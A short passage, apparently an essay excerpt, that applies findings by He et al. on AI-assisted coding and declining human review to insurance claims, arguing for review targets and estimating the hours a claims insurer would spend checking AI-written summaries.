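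The reassuring result about code quality is much harder to apply to lending and claims. Developers can run automated tests and restore an earlier version if something breaks. An insurer can reopen a claim, but usually does so only if the customer objects. A code reviewer can also see every line of the proposed change, whereas a claims handler who reads only a summary sees just what the software selected from the claim file.

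The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with generous budgets and many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains in output. Their reviewers might then have less extra work, but the firms would also save less time that they could use for checking.

The company's target counted finished changes, so managers could reach it without noticing that human review had declined. An insurer that counts only closed claims could make the same mistake. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance what may go through without human review.

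An insurer could, for example, have a handler read the whole file before refusing a claim but check only the eight decisive statements before paying one. With the times used above, 100 refusals at 50 minutes each and 900 payments at 12 minutes each would take about 263 hours. Fully checking all 1,000 claims would take 833 hours, 83 more than writing every summary by hand.
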